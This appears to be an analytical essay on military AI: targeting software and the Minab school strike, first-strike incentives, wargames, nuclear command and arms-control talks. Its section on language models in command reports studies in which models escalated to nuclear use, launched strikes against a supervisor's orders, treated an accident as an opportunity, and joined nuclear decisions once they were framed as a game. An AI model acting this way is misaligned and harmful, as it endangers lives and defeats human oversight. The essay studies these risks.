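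These findings come from officials speaking to the press, because the Pentagon hasn't published its own. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November, after the 3 November midterms, O'Connor reported that the findings were still unreleased.

Several experts have put most of the blame on people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compared Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the second killed ten civilians in 2021. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that Minab was a failure of basic doctrine. Bryant said that old imagery is common and that targeters should treat the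 first image and intelligence as only a start. A UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

On the evidence so far, the error at Minab came from people who had labelled the school a barracks years earlier, not from software misidentifying it. Maven may still have contributed by speeding the path from a database entry to a missile strike and by giving staff the impression that the target had already been checked. The building had stood there for years and America chose the day of the attack, so there should have been time to look at a recent photograph.

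Software could also have caught the mistake. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggested that a program could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Brian Hudson pointed out in Foreign Policy in Focus that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, while it was still investigating the strike.

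### Whether machines or people make worse mistakes

The 2024 briefing presented sharply opposed views on the law and ethics of targeting software. Noam Lubell, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, argued that existing systems couldn't recognise hostile intent. They couldn't distinguish a short soldier with a gun from a child with a toy, or a sniper from a wounded man slumped over a rifle, so he concluded that armies couldn't use such algorithms lawfully. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worried about deliberate deception, such as someone printing a pattern on a lamppost that would make a weapon identify it as a tank.

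Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer, replied that people make mistakes too. He thought it would be unethical not to let machines decide if they attack fewer wrong targets and miss fewer right ones, especially when people would be under pressure. Similarly, a former British officer said that a drone may not recognise a soldier trying to surrender, but that an artillery shell doesn't either.

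People disagree about this partly because they have different wars in mind. Lubell's examples are all of individuals, whose status depends on what they are doing and intend to do. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms firm Anduril, was thinking of landing craft in the Taiwan Strait and missile launchers with unmistakable signatures. He conceded that AI would be least relevant in urban fighting like that in Gaza. Lubell was also describing the systems of 2024. Better image recognition may weaken the objection about toy guns, but it would do less to answer the objection about intent.

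Tamir Hayman, who led Israeli military intelligence until 2021, accepted much of Dear's evidence but rejected the conclusion. Hayman said that in most of the army's tests the machine was "far, far, far more accurate" than people. But when machines did err, they made "horrible mistakes", so Hayman opposed automating strikes, while admitting that the gain in speed was tempting. The briefing gives no details of the tests, so readers cannot tell whether the tests resembled the confusion of a real battle.

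Dear's comparison of error rates also leaves out the number of attacks. If people approve 400 targets a day and are wrong about 5% of them, they make 20 mistakes. A machine that approves 5,000 a day makes 50 mistakes even if it is wrong only 1% of the time. The error rate would have to fall by a factor of 12.5 to keep the number of mistakes the same. Machine errors may also come in batches, because every copy of a program shares the same flaw, whereas a tired officer's misjudgment affects only the targets that officer reviews.

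Still, this doesn't justify human approval as armies now practise it. A person who spends 17 seconds on a recommendation, with the same outdated data as the machine, is unlikely to catch many of its mistakes. Hayman's position depends on reviewers having time and an independent source of information.

### Whether software could command

Several scholars doubt that software can advise a general, which is a bigger job than finding a launcher. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that optimists mistake war for a closed system with fixed rules. AI has done well in such systems, including chess and Go, but war has no fixed board and the enemy isn't limited to a list of legal moves.

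Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay take a more moderate view and expect AI to make human judgment more important in war. Machine learning is good at prediction, they argue, and has succeeded in business where companies have plenty of reliable data and know what they want. In war, the data are patchy and the enemy tries to corrupt them. Someone also has to decide what the army is trying to achieve and what it should risk, which a prediction can't settle.

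Tsvok has a more ambitious aim, a single system that would recommend decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command, as Hunder reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. Ukraine keeps a person in the loop for combat decisions, but Tsvok said that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow things down. *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, by Gatopoulos and Arhirova, quoted Tsvok in an earlier interview as saying that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy".

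Tsvok's worry is about the speed of decisions and the sceptics' argument is about their quality, so both could be right. In that case, the people an army can least replace would also be the ones slowing it down. How much that matters depends on the decision. A crew defending against a missile may have seconds, but a general choosing whether to attack a city usually has days. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest in the narrow tasks that software does best, and an army that also automates its broader decisions can't justify doing so by the pace of battle alone.

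### More targets without a strategy

In a 2026 essay, the defence editor raises a more basic objection to the enthusiasm for fast targeting, arguing that destroying more targets may not bring victory any closer. The editor accepts that speed can matter a great deal. Ukraine moved many of its air defences just before Russia invaded in 2022, and Russia's first strikes hit the sites they had left. Had Russia updated its targets faster, it might have destroyed the air defences and changed the course of the war. But these targets were few and plainly important.

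Armies often count targets because targets are easy to count. American commanders in Vietnam rewarded units with leave and medals for reporting more enemy dead, and according to the essay, modern targeting carries the same temptation. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde found a similar pattern in the use of precision weapons, and they compare such precision to a fine Swiss watch set three hours slow. Precision weapons made up 8% of the munitions America used in the Gulf war of 1991 and 68% of those it used in Iraq in 2003, yet the strikes of 2003 failed to kill the senior Iraqi leaders they were aimed at.

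In Iran, American forces hit 13,000 targets and Israel hit thousands more. When the essay appeared in late May, American intelligence estimated that Iran still had 75% of its pre-war missile launchers and 70% of its missiles. The editor asked whether hitting 4,000 targets a day would have been proportionately more effective than hitting 400. By July, according to O'Connor, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Better software might have found more of the hidden launchers, but Trump's aims in the war, to the extent they were defined, also depended on what Iran's leaders would do after losing the launchers.

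## Escalation, striking first and the proposed restraints

The Economist's gravest forecasts were about how AI would affect the decisions that leaders on both sides must make to end a war. *AI will transform the character of warfare* argued that faster combat would leave less time to negotiate a truce or halt escalation. It also argued that armies would trust software more because they feared an enemy that already trusted it, and that attackers might strike early at the other side's sensors and networks.

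The claim about truces looks weak. Leaders negotiate ceasefires over days or months, so it hardly matters whether a drone takes two seconds or two minutes to find a tank. Armies have used targeting software heavily in Ukraine and Iran, and by May 2026 both wars had reached what The Economist's departing defence editor called something like a stalemate, which leaves plenty of time for talks. The claim is more convincing about escalation. After an accident or a false alarm, a leader may have only minutes to find out what happened before somebody fires back, and software that fires back in seconds would remove that time.

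The pressure to trust machines because the enemy does already exists in air defence, where people can't track incoming missiles fast enough without software. The Economist's 2024 briefing summed it up as "AI begets AI". Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone-maker Vyriy, made the same argument bluntly in a speech to other arms-makers. He said robots might kill them all in 50 years but the Russians would do it within one, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Warfare Is at the Point of No Return. What Now?* (2026).

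Armies may also delegate decisions to software to signal resolve, a reason the leader didn't mention. In a wargame that the think-tank RAND ran for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed how much autonomy their weapons had for this purpose. A threat is more believable if the person making it can no longer call it off. An army might therefore delegate decisions even when its officers have time to make them, and hiring more officers wouldn't prevent this.

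### When it pays to strike first

The temptation to attack first is an old subject in nuclear strategy. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could talk themselves into war because each feared what the other feared. A simplified version of the problem needs only three numbers. Let W be the value of peace to a country, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the enemy does. If the country thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p*, waiting is worth (1 − *p*)W + *p*S on average, while striking first is worth F. Striking first is therefore the better choice when

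*p* > (W − F) / (W − S).

W is 0 in the table. All the numbers are invented, so they show the direction of each effect but not its size in a real war.

| Situation | F | S | Attack if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side depends much on networks | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| The country depends heavily on its own networks | −40 | −200 | 20% |
| The enemy does too, so striking first achieves more | −20 | −200 | 10% |
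| Both sides have backups and dispersed forces | −60 | −80 | 75% |

An army that would be crippled without its networks has more to lose from a surprise attack, so less fear of one is enough to justify attacking first. Each side can also work out that the other's threshold has fallen, which gives it a reason to expect an attack. This raises *p*, and the other side can work that out too.

Warning software affects the estimate of *p*. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* (1960) that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that for a given budget, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. Suppose a commander puts the chance of an attack today at 2%, and the software detects 95% of attacks but also raises an alarm on 5% of days without an attack. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 0.019 /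 (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%. A commander with a threshold of 40% would wait, but one with a threshold of 20% would attack, even though there is a 72% chance that the alarm was false. Better software would make false alarms rarer, which is probably the best argument that AI could calm a crisis.

Countries can raise the threshold by making sure they can still fight after a surprise attack. Backup communications, dispersed forces and practice at working without a network all bring S closer to F, and when the two are equal nobody gains by going first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling recommended forces that can survive as the best insurance against pre-emptive and false-alarm attacks. Some military AI helps. A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link, or a mesh of small computers that process data on the spot, makes attacking the network less worthwhile, whereas large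 cloud servers give the enemy an obvious target.

Another RAND study, for the American air force, concluded that when deterrence fails, a single technology typically enables the failure but isn't its main cause. In the calculation, too, dependence on networks doesn't give a country a reason to fight, but it means that a crisis has to produce less fear before the country strikes first.

### Wargames with human players

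For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green, a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple, over one of Green's small allies. The researchers randomly gave some players an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, left the others uncertain, and kept everything else the same. Purple's moves followed a script that led from a standoff to a limited missile strike and then to a broad conventional attack, which hit Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

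The two groups responded to the early crisis with similar force and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk throughout. But after the broad attack, the players who didn't know what Purple's AI could do chose significantly more aggressive conventional strikes, hoping to end the fighting by escalating it. The informed players preferred limited strikes and discussed attacking Purple's decision-support systems to slow the crisis down. This is close to the temptation The Economist described, but the motive was more cautious. Some uninformed players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse.

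CSIS took the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment can't show that. It tested the effect of not knowing what a rival's AI can do, and with 29 players it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In RAND's wargame, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to escalation that nobody intended. The researchers also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially of a wish to de-escalate. They called the work exploratory, and a single game can show how such an accident might happen but not how often. The results don't really conflict with those of the CSIS exercises, because people made all of Green's decisions there and had time to discuss them, while the danger in RAND's game came from weapons that acted before people could.

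### Language models in command

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also put five language models in charge of imaginary countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which appeared five months before the leader. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The simulation was run ten times per model for each of three opening situations. All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps, though GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attack for about 7% of its actions, and one of its justifications read "We have it! Let's use it."

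Those models are long obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Xu and colleagues in which 12 newer models still took catastrophic actions, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

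At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice because an accident pushed an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

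The effect of deadlines fits Schelling's problem. If waiting means certain defeat, W falls from the value of peace towards F, so very little fear is needed to justify an attack. But the rules of the game also explain some of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game, so conceding made losing more likely. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

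Models chose nuclear weapons much less often in an experiment without such rewards. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in situations written by experts. In crises that might escalate, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and most of these recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

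Even a rate that low adds up over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, almost half of such games would include one. Jensen and colleagues also found that answers were inconsistent. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

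None of this shows what a real commander would do. The models had no cities to lose and no voters or courts to answer to, and human players know that nobody will die. Rivera and colleagues, like Payne, also put the models in command, whereas The Economist was worried about officers who take advice from software. Jensen and colleagues did ask for advice, but no officer had to decide whether to follow it. A general might reject an extreme recommendation, or follow it because people tend to trust computers. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research on computer-assisted wargames, which found that games with heavy automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use, perhaps because the players felt the weight of their decisions less.

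### Whether AI favours defenders

The leader also raised a less alarming possibility, that fast targeting would favour defenders. The front in eastern Ukraine seems to support this. According to The Economist's farewell essay, the belt in which drones and artillery make movement deadly was once 5km deep and is now often closer to 30km. Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, thinks that large, fast-moving offensives are "unattainable" until robots fight robots at machine speed.

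Stephen Biddle of Columbia University replies that the revolution in sensors is easy to exaggerate, because armies find ways to counter new weapons. The hit rate of American GPS-guided Excalibur shells in Ukraine fell from 70% to 6% in a few months, and lasers may eventually make drones less effective too. William Owen, the editor of Military Strategy Magazine, blames the deadlock on the poor quality of the armies. He argues that $3,000 drones would be mostly irrelevant against Israeli equipment and training.

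The fighting in Lebanon partly supports Owen's view. Hizbullah used fibre-optic drones to inflict casualties on Israeli troops, and Israel responded by pushing deeper into the country. But although Israel controlled the air and had better surveillance, its soldiers still had to clear villages on foot. Drones are also less decisive in Ukraine than many videos make them look. One Ukrainian brigade needed more than 60 of them to halt two heavily modified tanks.

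AI has contributed little to the deadlock so far, because human pilots have steered most of the drones, and artillery and fortifications have also mattered a great deal. An advantage for defenders on the ground would not stop countries from attacking each other's networks from the air. American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran almost at will, though Iran still kept most of its missile launchers.

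A war over Taiwan could combine a strong defence with a strong temptation to strike first. Chinese troops would have to cross open water, where submarines could attack their supply lines. According to the essay, America expects to attack the "connective tissue" of China's forces more than individual ships and planes. Franz-Stefan Gady, an Austrian military analyst, warns that this would mean very fast attacks on many of the systems China also uses to control its nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would then have to guess whether America was trying to disarm them, because they would be losing the means to find out.

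### Human control of nuclear weapons, and hotlines

The leader urged China to accept America's call to rule out AI control of nuclear weapons. Of all its proposals, this one has made the most progress. In November 2024, five months after the leader appeared, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, according to a count by Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had said so in some form.

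These promises cover only the final decision. A president with minutes to decide relies on a warning, an assessment of the damage and a list of options, and software may shape all three. The promises are also hard to check. Russia is one of the seven, but it still has Perimetr, a Soviet-era system built to retaliate if an enemy kills the country's leaders. The Economist's briefing mentioned a rumour that Perimetr now relies on AI. With or without AI, such a system makes attacks on command networks more dangerous, and CSIS warned that blinding an enemy could trigger it.

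Hotlines are meant for the minutes after an alarm. In the seagull example, a believable call from the other leader could lower the commander's estimate from 28% towards 2%. The players in CSIS's exercises wanted such direct contact, and those who were uncertain about Purple's AI made more diplomatic approaches. But a call helps only if it comes before weapons are fired and the caller admits to a mistake. The models in Payne's games sometimes did the opposite. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity.

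Countries can take some precautions without an agreement. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a wargame about collisions between uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the participants concluded that America and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats.

### Limits inside the software

The Economist also wanted military AI to place a value on human life and to avoid destabilising targets such as nuclear early-warning satellites. Engineers could fairly easily put these satellites on a list of forbidden targets, but restraint that depends on judgment is harder to build in. Safety training has some effect, as the contrast between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests, and GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets even at its most aggressive. But GPT-5.2 showed much less restraint when it faced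 deadlines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

Anthropic and the Pentagon have been fighting over who should choose the limits. At the start of 2024, according to Rivera and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all prohibited military uses of their models. By 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's systems, and the company was asking only for explicit guarantees that they would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported that the dispute intensified sharply in January and escalated again in June. That month President Donald Trump issued an executive order that called for aggressive use of AI in national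 security, within existing laws and policies, and told the Pentagon to update its AI rules.

Pentagon officials said that fears about autonomous weapons were misplaced because a human always analyses the situation. If so, it is hard to see what Anthropic's condition on weapons would have stopped them doing. They have a better argument on principle, since an elected government has good reason not to let a supplier decide how it fights. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also said that the most dangerous course was to "remain in a human-driven world", which reflects the pressure The Economist predicted. A company's conditions are a weak defence against that pressure, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that doesn't impose them.

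### The talks in Geneva

An international agreement could bind governments whichever company they bought from, but the latest attempt achieved very little. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. A dozen countries were willing to negotiate one within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

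Supporters of the protocol made repeated concessions to win over Russia and America. By about two o'clock on the final night, the draft no longer promised a treaty and referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying whether it would be legally binding.

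Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but Ziegler (2026) described the result similarly in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Countries that want binding rules can still negotiate them outside the convention, though Russia and America would be free to stay away. Even a strict protocol on autonomous weapons might not have covered the software that worried The Economist most, because a program that recommends targets to an officer doesn't attack anything itself.
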